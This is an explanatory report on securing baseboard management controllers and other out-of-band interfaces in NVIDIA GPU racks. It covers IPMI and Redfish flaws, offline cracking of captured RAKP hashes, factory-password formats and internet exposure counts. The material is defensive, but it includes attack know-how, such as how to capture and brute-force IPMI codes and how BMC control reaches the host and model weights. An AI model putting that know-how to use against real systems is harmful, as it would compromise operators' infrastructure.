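# Isolating Out-of-Band Management Networks in GPU Clusters

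## What is out-of-band management, and what does it control in a GPU cluster?

Out-of-band management means controlling a server, network switch or power unit through a separate interface that works without the device's operating system or the network that carries its ordinary traffic. Administrators use it to restart a crashed server, install an operating system on a machine that has none, or find out why a switch has stopped forwarding traffic. Everyday management is usually in-band, which means it goes through the running operating system, usually over the production network. For example, an administrator logs in remotely and runs commands, or a program on the server reports temperatures and load. In-band management is quick and familiar, but it stops working when the operating system or the network it depends on fails.

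A GPU cluster joins hundreds or thousands of servers full of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that train and run large AI models) so that they can share one job. In a cluster that size, some machine is nearly always hung or half-installed, and without remote access staff would have to carry a screen and keyboard to it. Every server, switch and power unit therefore has a management interface that staff and software can reach remotely. An interface that can rescue a machine can also be used to take it over, so operators try to keep these interfaces away from ordinary users. NVIDIA's *Networking Physical Topologies*, part of the reference design for its GB300 racks, places the management ports on a network "physically isolated from system users".

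### The computer inside the server

On a server, out-of-band management is handled by the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the motherboard. It has its own processor, memory, flash storage, operating system (often Linux), user accounts and network address. In *Lights Out*, a 2026 talk at the Black Hat security conference, HD Moore described the BMC as "an always-on server attached to your server". Dell sells its version as iDRAC and HPE as iLO; other manufacturers build on AMI's MegaRAC firmware or the open-source OpenBMC. The main server, with the large processors and the GPUs, is called the host.

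The BMC is almost always on because it runs on standby power, which flows whenever the machine has mains electricity. It boots as soon as someone plugs the server in, before the host has run any code, and stays up after the host shuts down. CISA (2023), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, includes in its definition of BMCs that they allow remote control even when the system is off. The BMC connects to the network through its own socket or one it shares with the host.

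This separation makes the BMC harder to defend. Security software on the host does not run on the BMC and can detect little of what happens there. Reinstalling the host's operating system or replacing its disks does not change the BMC's firmware, settings or accounts, because they are stored on a separate flash chip.

With one administrator login to a BMC, a person can:

- turn the host on or off, or reset it in the middle of a job;
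- use the host's keyboard, mouse and screen from a distance, as if standing in front of it;
- attach a disk image as virtual boot media, which the host treats as a USB drive and can start from;
- install new firmware, both on the BMC itself and, on many models, on the host;
- open the host's serial console, the plain text channel on which a server prints its boot messages and often offers a login.

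Cisco's guide to a current GPU server, the UCS C880A M8, covers remote keyboard and screen, virtual media, boot control and firmware upgrades as routine administration. An attacker who gains access to these features can control the host. The NSA (2023), the US signals intelligence agency, warned that attackers could use a BMC to alter data on any attached storage and spread malicious code through a network. It also warned that they could disable Secure Boot, which prevents unsigned software from starting, and the Trusted Platform Module, a chip that protects keys and records what the machine booted.

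### Why model weights raise the stakes

Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware and software can run the model. NVIDIA estimates that one GB300 compute tray (a server with four GPUs) is enough for a model of up to about 1.9 trillion parameters, at four bits each. A single tray can therefore hold a complete copy of a very large model in GPU memory, and a single BMC manages that tray. Copies may also be stored on local disk. NVIDIA's *Hardware* chapter for the DGX GB200 lists four 3.84-terabyte cache drives in each tray.

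Control of a BMC can be enough to reach those files. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* recounts how the company's own security testers took apart a widely used AMI firmware package, found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits. Once they controlled the BMC, they used its remote screen and keyboard to change how the host started, and obtained a command line on the host without any of its passwords. The host's disk was unencrypted, so they could read its contents.

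That machine had Secure Boot switched off, which made the job easier, but the team also showed that it could turn Secure Boot off from the BMC by writing to the chip that stores the host's firmware settings. Disk encryption would have been a better obstacle, but only a partial one, because a server has to decrypt weights to use them.

On some hardware, the BMC can read the host's memory more directly, through a built-in window. Moore cites 2019 research that did this on HPE's iLO4 and Dell's iDRAC, without running software on the host or doing anything its operating system could detect. On the HPE controller, researchers used this access to recover the NotPetya malware's keys from a locked machine. These are older designs, and the research doesn't show that current GPU trays have the same window, but it suggests that operators should ask the manufacturer.

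### IPMI and Redfish

Software talks to BMCs mainly through two protocols. The older one, IPMI (Intelligent Platform Management Interface), usually listens on UDP port 623. Its newer replacement, Redfish, is a web interface that runs over encrypted HTTPS connections. According to NVIDIA's *Manual Addition of GB200/GB300 Rack Entries*, NVIDIA's cluster software controls the power of newly added GB200 and GB300 trays over Redfish by default, with IPMI as the alternative.

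IPMI remains on the device even when administrators use Redfish for daily work. NVIDIA's introduction to the DGX B200, an eight-GPU server, lists a single BMC port that supports Redfish, IPMI, a web page, remote keyboard and screen, and the monitoring protocol SNMP. Design flaws in IPMI's login have been public since 2013, so the service is a security concern even when no one uses it.

### Switches, consoles and power

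Every device in Lenovo's GB300 rack, not just the servers, has a dedicated management interface, according to Lenovo's *Management options* page. The damage each interface allows depends on what its device does.

Administrators log in to a switch's operating system through its management port. Anyone who controls that operating system can cut links, copy traffic, or move a server from one network to another. On a management switch, moving a server this way can undo the isolation of the management network. The NVLink switches in a GPU rack join its 72 GPUs into what behaves like one large processor, so an attacker who restarts or reconfigures those switches can stop any job that spans the rack.

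Many switches and servers also have a serial port for a text console, which keeps working when the device's network settings are wrong. A console server connects to many of these ports and makes them available over the network. This is risky because one login may open dozens of consoles, including some where an administrator's last session is still open. A console also often gives access to startup and recovery menus that appear before the normal login. Each NVLink switch in the GB200 rack has a serial port, but NVIDIA's *Networking* chapter marks it as not connected, so an operator who wants remote consoles there has to cable them separately.

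Power equipment provides the coarsest form of control. A power distribution unit (PDU) is a rack power strip, often with a network interface that can measure and switch individual outlets. Anyone who controls that interface can turn off whatever is plugged in, repeatedly if they want. Dense GPU racks instead use power shelves, which are sets of power supplies that feed a shared metal bar running down the rack. According to Lenovo, the shelf's controller handles firmware updates, power management and health readings.

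A DGX GB200 rack draws about 120 kilowatts and has eight power shelves of 33 kilowatts each, so any four can carry the load. This redundancy gives less protection against an intruder than against ordinary failures, because all eight shelf controllers normally sit on the same network. If they also share a password, an intruder who gets into one can get into the rest just as easily, and losing five shelves would leave the rack without enough power.

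A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor and operating system, and often its own BMC. The DPU in these racks, NVIDIA's BlueField-3, carries the tray's storage and in-band management traffic. NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* describes a mode in which all of the host's traffic on the card passes through the card's software before reaching the host. In that mode, an attacker who used the card's BMC to replace that software could read or change unencrypted storage traffic without logging in to the server. Traffic between GPUs would not pass through this software because it uses other cards.

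### The vocabulary of separation

Four terms recur in discussions of how to isolate these devices. A VLAN is a logical network on shared switches. Its ports behave as if they had a switch to themselves, and traffic to another VLAN must cross a router. A VRF is a separate routing table inside a router or switch. Networks in one VRF have no path to networks in another unless someone configures it. An access list (ACL) is a set of rules on a switch, router or other device that specify which addresses and ports may communicate. A jump host is a hardened, logged machine that administrators must go through to reach a restricted network.

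NVIDIA's *Networking Planning and Design* guide for GB200 and GB300 clusters shows the first two in use. In the first group of eight racks, the compute trays' in-band connections use VLANs 101 and 102, while the racks' management ports use 111 and 112. The design also has three VRFs above the VLANs, one each for out-of-band management, in-band traffic and storage.

Some machines have to connect to both the in-band and out-of-band networks. A head node is a server that installs and controls the cluster's other machines, and it must reach a hung tray's BMC to restart the tray. In NVIDIA's *Understanding Your Grace-Blackwell Systems*, each management node has one port for its own BMC and another that gives its operating system direct access to the BMC network.

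### Counting the interfaces in one rack

The GB200 NVL72 and its successor, the GB300 NVL72, are racks that NVIDIA designed as single units of 72 GPUs. Each has 18 compute trays, 9 NVLink switch trays and 2 management switches, plus power shelves.

In the GB200 version, a compute tray has one management port for its host BMC and one for each of its two BlueField-3 DPUs. An NVLink switch tray has one port for its BMC and two for the switch's operating system. According to NVIDIA's *NVLink Switch Planning and Design*, all three are cabled to the management switches in the rack. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes one BMC port on the front of each power shelf. A GB300 compute tray has only one BlueField-3, so the rack has 18 fewer management ports.

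| Management interface | One GB200 rack | One GB300 rack | 64 GB200 racks | 64 GB300 racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tray BMCs | 18 | 18 | 1,152 | 1,152 |
| DPU BMCs | 36 | 18 | 2,304 | 1,152 |
| NVLink switch BMCs | 9 | 9 | 576 | 576 |
| NVLink switch operating system ports | 18 | 18 | 1,152 | 1,152 |
| Power shelf controllers | 8 | 8 | 512 | 512 |
| Management switches | 2 | 2 | 128 | 128 |
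| Total | 91 | 73 | 5,824 | 4,672 |

The GB300 figure is consistent with the parts list in NVIDIA's *Appendix B*, which specifies 71 copper cables per rack for the out-of-band network. The rack has 71 interfaces, not counting the two management switches.

However, NVIDIA's documents differ on the number of management links per compute tray. *Network Logical Architecture*, from the same GB300 design, shows three, which would bring the total to 89 cables. The cabling instructions in the *Appendix* to NVIDIA's network configuration guide list two, one for the host BMC and one for the BlueField-3, and leave the tray's remaining 1-gigabit port unconnected. Two links fit the parts list and three do not, so two is very likely right; the higher figure may be left over from the GB200. NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture*, a design for cloud providers, lists one link per tray for either model. Equipment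 also varies, with Lenovo's *Rack front view* allowing for either six or eight power shelves, so an operator should count the cables in the actual rack.

The 64-rack columns correspond to 4,608 GPUs, one of the cluster sizes in NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* chapter for the GB200. The GB200 has about five management interfaces for every four GPUs, and the GB300 has about one per GPU.

Both totals cover only the GPU racks, so they are too low for a whole cluster. At 4,608 GPUs, the same GB200 design needs 520 InfiniBand switches to connect the racks. Each switch has a management port, which brings the GB200 count above 6,300. Storage systems, head nodes, Ethernet switches and any PDUs in conventional racks raise the count further.

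In NVIDIA's *BCM Networking Setup*, deployment engineers give a tool three files: a description of the site, a list of cables, and the factory's record of each device's hardware address. The tool then works out the network addresses and generates the switch configurations, so staff don't have to set up 6,000 interfaces by hand. This automation also means that one wrong line in a template can affect every rack in the building.

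## Why can these devices not be trusted to protect themselves?

Every interface counted above has a login, but a password isn't enough to protect it on an ordinary network. IPMI's login procedure (RAKP) will send anyone, on request, a value computed from the account's password. Redfish and the BMC's web page don't have this flaw, but researchers keep finding others in the firmware that runs them, including some that let an attacker in without a password.

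### The IPMI login, message by message

A program that logs in to a BMC over IPMI 2.0 is called the client. The login goes like this:

1. The client asks to open a session and proposes a set of cryptographic algorithms. The BMC replies with a number for the session.
2. In RAKP message 1, the client sends a username, the role it wants (such as administrator) and a nonce, which is a random number for one-time use.
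3. In RAKP message 2, the BMC sends its own nonce, its device identifier and a code computed from that account's password.
4. In RAKP message 3, the client sends a similar code to prove that it has the password too.
5. In RAKP message 4, the BMC confirms, and the session begins.

The code in message 2 is an HMAC, a short value that combines a secret key with a message. Only someone with the same key can reproduce it. Its formula is:

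`code = HMAC(K, Sc | Sb | Nc | Nb | G | r | n | u)`

K is the account's password. Sc and Sb are the client's and the BMC's numbers for the session, Nc and Nb are their nonces, and G is the device identifier. The last three items are the requested role, the length of the username and the username. The bars mean "followed by". In OpenBMC's source code, the session numbers take 4 bytes each, the nonces and the identifier 16 bytes each, and the role 1 byte.

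Once message 2 arrives, the client has every item in the formula except K. An attacker can save the code, drop the connection and repeat the calculation on other hardware with different candidate passwords until the result matches the saved code. One exchange allows any number of guesses. The attacker never sends message 3, so the BMC records no failed login and does not lock the account. Staff could notice an unfamiliar address using port 623, but only if they monitor the network itself.

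The flaw, catalogued as CVE-2013-4786, is that the BMC proves its identity before the client does. Raptor Computing Systems' firmware source describes messages 1 and 2 as mutual challenges, which IPMI 1.5 did not have. The BMC has to prove its identity too, so that an administrator doesn't send commands to an impostor.

Manufacturers can't simply leave the code out, because ordinary clients expect it. The widely used open-source client ipmitool has a function that recomputes the code and compares it with the BMC's, as a copy of its source hosted by CentOS shows. Supermicro built its own variant of RAKP as a workaround, but warned a customer that only the BMC's web page and Supermicro's own tool would work with the variant turned on.

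On some BMCs, an attacker also needs a valid username, because the BMC doesn't return a code for invented ones. This is a weak obstacle when the device uses a public factory name, such as ADMIN on Supermicro servers or root on Dell's. Moore recommends a random username on every device, which helps only if the firmware keeps the name secret. The AMI firmware that NVIDIA's testers examined compared usernames character by character and stopped at the first mismatch, so its reply time revealed how much of a guessed name was correct.

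### Why BMCs store recoverable passwords

A well-built website stores a one-way hash of each user's password instead of the password itself. The hash is easy to compute from the password but impractical to reverse, so someone who steals the database still has to guess the passwords. When a user logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash.

In RAKP, the client never sends its password, and the BMC needs the original characters as the key for its own HMAC. Every BMC that supports the standard login therefore has to store its IPMI passwords in a form it can turn back into text. Manufacturers encrypt them, but the BMC also needs the decryption key, so the protection depends on where that key is stored.

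Moore compares three ways of handling the key that encrypts a BMC's stored passwords. OpenBMC derives the key from a file stored beside the encrypted passwords, so anyone who can read the BMC's files can recover every password on that unit. Supermicro compiles one constant key into its firmware, so anyone who extracts it from a public firmware image can decrypt a password database exported from any machine with that firmware. Lenovo ties the key to a security chip on each board, which limits the damage to one machine. The AMI firmware in NVIDIA's audit also kept its keys next to the encrypted passwords, and the testers recovered the complete user database.

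An intruder who takes over one BMC can often learn its passwords without guessing. If the operator has reused them, the intruder can log in elsewhere.

### Logins that need no password

IPMI 2.0 has two other old defects. The first, CVE-2013-4784, involves cipher suites, which are numbered combinations of algorithms for authentication, integrity checks and encryption. Suite 0 uses none of the three. openUBMC's *IPMI 通道安全套件相关表项详情*, documentation for an open-source BMC firmware, labels it "no password". If a BMC allows suite 0, a client that selects it needs only a valid username to log in.

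The second is the anonymous account, whose username is empty. If the account is active and its password is blank or easy to guess, a client can log in without a username. IPMI 1.5 and 2.0 both allow this.

Operators can switch off suite 0 and anonymous accounts in the BMC's settings, but the IPMI specification requires the disclosure in message 2, so it can't be switched off while keeping standard IPMI. Dell's *Data Domain* support notice states that no patch exists and recommends disabling IPMI over the network, which is the only complete fix.

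Choosing a stronger cipher suite doesn't solve the problem either. IBM's *IPMI best practices* recommends suite 17 where it is available, because it replaces the ageing SHA-1 algorithm with SHA-256. But the BMC still sends a code computed from the password. For years, suite 17 had some accidental protection because no public tool could use GPUs to guess passwords against the SHA-256 version, but Moore reports that one now exists.

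The RAKP and suite 0 defects have been public since 2013, when security researcher Dan Farmer published them. Public testing tools followed in July of that year. On 26 July, US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team at the time, issued alert TA13-207A, which, according to Moore, identified IPMI's design itself as the problem. IBM still refers readers to the alert in its guidance and tells them to restrict IPMI to a management VLAN with strong network controls. The specification did not change to remove the flaw. Its April 2015 revision, the latest listed in the copy from Intel (2015), clarifies how systems use device identifiers.

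### How long a password lasts

Since the BMC can't limit the number of guesses, the password has to be too hard to guess, however fast an attacker can try. Factory passwords used to be easy to guess. The security company Rapid7 (2013) listed the default passwords of seven BMC brands, and only HP gave each machine a different one. Supermicro's default was ADMIN for both username and password.

Supermicro has given each new system its own password since November 2019, after California banned shared default passwords. The password is printed on a sticker on the chassis. The username is still ADMIN, and Supermicro's specification describes the password as "a string of exactly 10 uppercase alphabetic letters".

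Because the format is published, attackers know that there are 26^10, or about 141 trillion, possible passwords, with 26 choices for each of 10 letters. The security company Lava estimated in July 2026 that eight GPUs could try them all in about an hour (Help Net Security, *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login*, 2026). On average, attackers would find the password in half that time. The format would offer ample protection if they had to guess through the BMC and it accepted only a few guesses a minute.

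HPE's factory passwords are shorter. Lava describes them as eight characters drawn from capital letters and digits, which gives 36^8, or about 2.8 trillion, possible passwords. In Lava's laboratory, a server with eight RTX 6000 PRO cards searched all of them in 32 seconds, at about 88 billion guesses per second.

The table below applies this measured speed to several formats. Lava gives a more cautious estimate for Supermicro passwords, an hour instead of the table's 27 minutes. Actual speeds depend on the cards and the algorithm.

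| Password format | Possibilities | Time to try all of them at 88 billion per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8 digits | 100 million | about a thousandth of a second |
| 8 characters from a set of 34 | 1.8 trillion | 20 seconds |
| 8 capital letters and digits | 2.8 trillion | 32 seconds |
| 10 capital letters | 141 trillion | 27 minutes |
| 20 capital letters | 2 × 10^28 | 7 billion years |
| 20 letters (either case) and digits | 7 × 10^35 | 2.5 × 10^17 years |

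Length matters far more than the choice of characters. Doubling Supermicro's 10 letters to 20 would multiply the work of guessing the password by 141 trillion. IPMI 2.0 accepts passwords of up to 20 characters, and a random one of that length is hopeless to guess, even with a million such servers. It has to be random because a memorable 20-character phrase may appear on a list of likely passwords.

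The first two rows come from Moore, who describes HPE's formats differently from Lava. In a set of eleven photographed factory labels, six passwords consisted only of digits. The sample is small, but a single generator choosing uniformly from letters and digits would almost never produce that result. Moore concludes that HPE has used two formats, one with eight digits and one with eight characters from a set of 34. Moore's team had searched only the digit format. If the 34 characters are all capital letters or digits, Lava's search covers both formats and would find a password in either one in under a minute, so the disagreement makes no practical difference.

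### Lava's test at a GPU provider

Lava also tried the Supermicro calculation on real machines. It chose two neighbouring addresses at a US company that rents out bare-metal GPU servers (whole physical machines) and whose published policy allows testing of its internet-facing systems. Both machines had recent X13DEM boards. The researchers captured the codes from their BMCs and recovered a password from each, both in the factory format. They stopped before logging in and told the provider the same day. The provider then closed the exposure.

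BTW Media cautions that this evidence covers two machines, not every X13DEM server or Supermicro customer. Lava stopped before logging in, so it didn't confirm what the accounts could do. The passwords are almost certainly correct, however. A code of the usual 20 bytes has far more possible values than there are ten-letter passwords, so a wrong candidate would almost never match by chance.

The test is especially relevant to GPU clusters because they contain the same hardware the attack uses. A customer who rents one eight-GPU server for an afternoon could try every password in the Supermicro format, and could attack the provider's own BMCs this way if the provider's network let them connect.

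Lava notified Supermicro in June 2026. According to Help Net Security, the company accepted that the attack was plausible with current GPUs and said it would review the password format for future hardware, including longer passwords. It also repeated its advice to change factory passwords during setup and to use management VLANs and access lists. An older Supermicro white paper called the standard RAKP hash "typically weak" and recommended blocking UDP port 623 on unsecured networks.

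### Flaws in the firmware

A random 20-character password protects an account only if the firmware checks it correctly. BMC firmware is a large body of code that runs for years, often without the defences standard on ordinary computers. Three investigations since 2023 show how much can go wrong.

In NVIDIA's audit of AMI's firmware, made public in 2023, most of the capabilities the testers used required a login, but one did not. The code that recorded login attempts copied text into a fixed amount of memory without checking its length, and the testers used the overflow to run their own code before logging in. NVIDIA notes that the firmware lacked several standard protections, such as loading programs at unpredictable addresses and refusing to run code from the stack (the memory that holds temporary data). AMI patched the flaws and coordinated fixes with its customers, but operators still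 have to install the server manufacturer's update.

In 2025, Binarly, a firmware security company, reported two flaws (CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198) in how Supermicro's BMCs validate new firmware. Validation is supposed to ensure that a BMC installs only images the manufacturer has approved. An intruder who can bypass it can replace the BMC's own software, and the replacement survives anything staff do to the host. Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* quotes a Binarly researcher who says that the flaws affect servers in AI data centres. After Supermicro patched an earlier vulnerability, Binarly examined the surrounding code and found these more serious flaws.

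Moore's 2026 audit was much broader. The team unpacked 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, used several AI models to search the decompiled code for flaws, and then tried to disprove each lead. They confirmed 123 findings across 31 vendors and drafted 35 advisories for eight of those vendors. They rated 23 findings critical or high and the other 100 medium or lower.

Tests on nine physical servers produced 15 proofs of code execution, which means many of the 123 findings rest on emulation or code analysis. Exploiting most of the flaws requires a valid login. But on three vendors' firmware, the team combined flaws into four attacks that give an attacker without a login an administrator session.

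Even a strong password does not protect against several IPMI flaws. Some firmware lost track of how far a login had progressed and checked the client's proof against a fixed default value instead of the account's password. Firmware from three vendors accepted commands in an open session without the integrity check that both sides had agreed on. An attacker who learned the session's number could therefore insert a command with the privileges of the logged-in user, which might be a monitoring program that stays connected all day. One of the three also numbered its sessions predictably.

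OpenBMC is particularly relevant to GPU clusters. According to binreaper (2026), a pseudonymous security researcher, the BMC on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU and some DGX systems uses OpenBMC's web server. Moore's company, runZero, disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI code on 15 September 2026, including one that lets an attacker bypass the login. Manufacturers adapt OpenBMC to their own products, so an operator has to ask each manufacturer whether its version is affected and which update contains the fix.

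Console servers and power equipment have these problems too. Lantronix, which makes console servers, and Eaton, which makes power equipment, together account for 20 of the 123 findings. Every Eaton PXG gateway came with the same SSH host key, so anyone who extracts the key from one can impersonate the others. An APC management card for power equipment accepted a leftover demonstration password once someone had uploaded a particular file. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists power devices from Raritan among the eight affected product families, alongside BMCs from Dell, HPE, Supermicro and others.

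Manufacturers have fixed some of these flaws, but at different times. runZero's *CVE-2024-38508, an N-day story* (todb, 2026) describes a flaw the audit found in Lenovo's firmware that was already publicly known. For other flaws, runZero is withholding technical details until the manufacturers have had time to respond. In the meantime, it recommends allowing access to unpatched devices only from trusted addresses or a dedicated management network.

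### Are Redfish and prompt patching enough?

An operator could reasonably object that most of these problems come from an old protocol and neglected updates. They could turn IPMI off, manage everything over Redfish, set a random password on each device and install every update promptly. A separate network might then look like an expensive precaution against problems they have already solved.

Much of the objection is right. Turning IPMI off stops the disclosure in message 2 and removes suite 0 and anonymous IPMI logins. Moore says that Redfish-only operation avoids most of the attack surface. Random passwords also make the many flaws that require a login harder to exploit. An operator who took all these steps would be much safer than most.

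But Redfish and the web interfaces have serious flaws too. One of the Redfish and web defects in Moore's audit lets an attacker run commands with full control of the BMC without logging in. Eclypsium, another firmware security company, had earlier found flaws in AMI's firmware that allowed the same attack through Redfish. In 2026, Cisco disclosed a flaw in its management controllers, CVE-2026-20093, that lets anyone who can reach the web interface change any user's password, including the administrator's. A random password doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can replace it. runZero's *Latest Cisco Integrated Management Controller vulnerabilities* gives the flaw's severity as 9.8 out of 10.

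Less severe flaws can also matter more when Redfish is the only way in. Three of the four flaws that binreaper reported in OpenBMC's web server let someone who hasn't logged in exhaust its memory or crash it. The server is supposed to limit requests from unknown clients to 4 kilobytes, but in one case it didn't apply the limit, and in another it had none. These flaws don't give an attacker control of the host, but they can disable the interface staff would use to restart a hung machine. With IPMI off, the rack's power equipment may be the only other way to restart it remotely.

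The fourth flaw affects logins that use certificates instead of passwords. In one optional mode, the server accepted certificates issued for a much broader group of names than the operator intended. Replacing passwords with certificates, though good practice, would not have protected against this flaw.

Operators also cannot patch promptly unless a patch exists and they hear about it. Binreaper reported the four flaws on 23 February 2026. OpenBMC's maintainers published fixes for two of them on 21 April, about eight weeks later. As of mid-May, the other two were still unfixed, including the one binreaper considered most severe.

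Even the published fixes were easy to miss. The project issued an advisory for only one, and a maintainer said it would not get a CVE number, which many manufacturers and security databases use to track flaws. Binreaper found that Intel's download page still offered firmware from January 2026 that contained the flaw, and that Intel closed the report as outside the scope of its reward programme. Binreaper doesn't blame the maintainers, who had fixed the code and had no duty to follow up with every company that used it. This is one researcher's account, but it shows how an operator could install every available update and remain vulnerable.

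Vendors sometimes handle security flaws well. IBM's *Security Bulletin* for CVE-2026-7868 describes a flaw that lets read-only users of OpenBMC's web interface make themselves administrators, lists the affected versions and names the firmware that fixes it. But *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets* reports that when attackers began exploiting a Redfish flaw in AMI's firmware, only some of the affected manufacturers had released patches.

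Patches also can't protect against flaws that no one has reported. Moore knows of only one other published flaw in the IPMI protocol layer between 2013 and this audit, yet the new flaws were in firmware that anyone could download. For 33 of the 40 vendors, the team could unpack a complete file system with ordinary tools and no secret keys. Attackers can do the same, and AI models have made reading the firmware much faster, so the 123 findings are probably not the last.

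The Redfish plan also leaves out many console servers and PDUs, which rely on SSH, SNMP or their own web pages. Turning off IPMI on the servers does not protect these devices. SSH is not automatically safer. On HPE's older iLO4 controller, Moore's team found a flaw in the SSH service that exposed the factory password before login. Huawei's openUBMC firmware had a default SNMP key with administrator rights that kept working after a password reset.

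Isolation protects all of these devices because an attacker who can't send packets to an interface can't exploit its flaws over the network, known or unknown. It does much less against an intruder who is already on the management network, for example through a compromised BMC in the same rack, so strong passwords and current firmware are still necessary.

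## How many management interfaces are exposed, and have attackers used them?

Advice to keep management interfaces off the internet is more than a decade old, but many operators still don't follow it. In 2026, two teams each found about 24,000 devices on public addresses that would send a stranger a value computed from an account's password. One team also found that more than a fifth of the devices it reached had flaws that let an attacker in without a password. Attackers have used management interfaces to spread ransomware and wipe disks, although no known public report describes such an attack on a GPU cluster.

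### Lava's count of IPMI addresses

On 6 May 2026, Lava, the company that recovered the two passwords at a GPU provider, counted 36,872 public addresses where a BMC answered over IPMI. It found them through Shodan, a search engine that continuously scans the internet and records which devices answer. According to BTW Media, 24,650 of the addresses (66.9 percent) returned at least one code derived from a password.

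Lava then checked the codes against weak passwords. At 2,340 addresses, a named account such as ADMIN or root had a password from a public wordlist, and many of these matched within minutes. At another 6,240 addresses, the BMC returned a code for an empty username, and the code matched a weak password. If no address belongs to both groups, the two groups make up 35 percent of the addresses that returned a code. Help Net Security reported a similar estimate, that about a third of the captured codes could be recovered from wordlists or factory formats.

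A matching password doesn't show that the account could still log in, or that an intruder had ever used it. An address also doesn't reliably identify one server, because it can lead to several machines and can pass to a new owner after the scan. Supermicro accounted for more than half of the responding BMCs, but we can't tell whether its customers are more careless than others without knowing how many servers each manufacturer has in use.

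Finding exposed devices takes little skill. A writer for the SANS Internet Storm Center searched Google for words that appear on HPE's iLO login page and got more than 24,000 results. That number is a poor estimate of how many devices are exposed, but attackers can use the results to find targets.

### runZero's scan of all management devices

Lava counted only devices that answered over IPMI. Moore's team at runZero looked for every kind of out-of-band device, and published the results in August 2026. The team wrote 79 Shodan searches, one for each class of device, and merged the results into 170,869 addresses. Its scanner then tried 63 ports on each address and applied 148 rules to identify whatever answered. In all, 126,151 hosts did, as Moore's Black Hat slides show:

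| Type of device | Hosts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| BMC | 83,659 | 66.3% |
| Suspected decoy | 27,796 | 22.0% |
| Unclassified | 6,754 | 5.4% |
| Console server | 6,345 | 5.0% |
| PDU | 875 | 0.7% |
| Network keyboard-and-screen device (IP KVM) | 707 | 0.6% |
| Intel AMT (remote management built into Intel PCs) | 15 | 0.01% |

Honeypots are decoy machines that imitate vulnerable devices so that their owners can study attacks. runZero used nine tests to spot them. Some had certificates that named them as honeypots, and others had 12 or more open ports, which is more than a real controller normally has. The scanner stopped testing a host after flagging it. More than one host in five was a suspected decoy, so a count that doesn't filter them out is probably too high.

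The 6,345 console servers deserve more attention than their 5 percent share suggests, because each one may lead to dozens of switches and servers.

Redfish requests got responses from 84,765 hosts, more than twice the 40,634 that responded to IPMI. An operator who blocks only UDP port 623 at the network edge could therefore leave a BMC's web interface open to the internet.

Of the 40,634 hosts that answered IPMI, 24,129 returned a password-derived code, within about 2 percent of Lava's count. Another 7,614, or 18.7 percent, accepted a login with an empty username; Lava's comparable share was 16.9 percent. The close agreement makes both counts more believable, but both teams got addresses from Shodan and would probably miss the same devices.

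The scan also found that about half of the IPMI hosts (20,017) listed cipher suite 0, which has no authentication, among the suites they offered. Only 697 completed a session with it. A tool that reads the list without trying the login would report nearly 29 times as many vulnerable devices as one that tries it, so operators should check which method a tool uses.

### Has exposure fallen since 2013?

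In 2013, Bonkoski, Bielawski and Halderman of the University of Michigan counted about 100,000 exposed controllers, of which roughly 40 percent were vulnerable, according to Moore. That November, Rapid7's *Supermicro IPMI Firmware Vulnerabilities* reported more than 35,000 public IPMI interfaces from Supermicro alone.

Exposure has probably fallen from the earlier count of 100,000, but by much less than the 2026 counts of 36,872 and 40,634 suggest. Those two counts cover only IPMI, and runZero found 83,659 BMCs when it included other services. The methods differ too much to give a reliable trend.

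In June 2023, the NSA and CISA published guidance on protecting BMCs, and a directive gave US federal agencies 14 days to take exposed management interfaces off the internet. The directive did not bind private companies, including those that run GPU clusters.

### Public and internal devices compared

runZero also ran the same tests on 130,448 devices from the inventories of corporate networks. The table below comes from the comparison in Moore's Black Hat slides, which uses a slightly different public population from the one above. Percentages are shares of all devices in each column.

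| Measure | Public internet | Internal sample |
|---|---|---|
| All out-of-band devices | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| BMCs | 82,455 | 130,430 |
| Return a password-derived code | 23,288 (18.6%) | 61,817 (47.4%) |
| Exploitable without a credential, through flaws known before | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| Exploitable without a credential, including runZero's new findings | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |

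The last two rows leave out attacks that first work out a password from a captured code. Including interfaces with guessable passwords would raise both totals, but the size of the increase depends on how many of those interfaces are also exploitable in other ways.

The rise from 2.0 to 22.9 percent came from runZero's research, which revealed flaws that were already in the devices' firmware. An operator whose scan found no flaws in 2025 could have had the same devices fail a scan a year later without changing them.

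The public percentages are also lower than they should be for a fair comparison. runZero kept the suspected decoys in the public total, while the internal sample had none. Taking 27,796 decoys out of the public column leaves about 97,600 devices. The share exploitable through older flaws then rises slightly, from 2.0 to 2.5 percent, and the share that includes the new findings rises from 22.9 to 29.5 percent. That last figure is almost identical to the internal 29.2 percent. (This assumes that both public populations held about the same number of decoys.)

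Devices with older flaws are still much rarer on the internet than inside companies, but the difference disappears when the new flaws are included. Moore attributes the lower public rates to survivor bias. Attackers soon compromise internet-facing devices with well-known flaws, or owners take them down, so later scans find only the devices that remain. The results for the new flaws are consistent with this explanation, because runZero had only just found them and no one had yet had time to attack or remove devices because of them.

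Another possible explanation is that owners of public devices are more likely to hear about a problem. Shadowserver, a non-profit security group, continuously scans for exposed IPMI and shows the results on a public dashboard. DIVD's *Server Management Interfaces security issues* records that Dutch volunteers searched worldwide for exposed management interfaces and notified the owners.

Internet-exposed interfaces also seem to differ from internal ones in equipment or settings. About 68 percent of the password-derived codes that runZero captured on the internet used MD5, compared with 0.1 percent of those from internal networks, nearly all of which used SHA-1.

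Logins with an empty username, an old weakness, worked on 6.0 percent of public devices but only 2.5 percent of internal ones. If attackers and owners had removed every easy target from the internet, the public rate should be lower. Survivor bias probably explains some of the differences between public and internal devices, but it can't explain all of them.

A BMC exposed to the internet by a cabling or routing mistake hasn't been through years of attacks, so the rates for internal BMCs are a better guide to how vulnerable it is than the rates for public ones.

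### Why the published percentages differ

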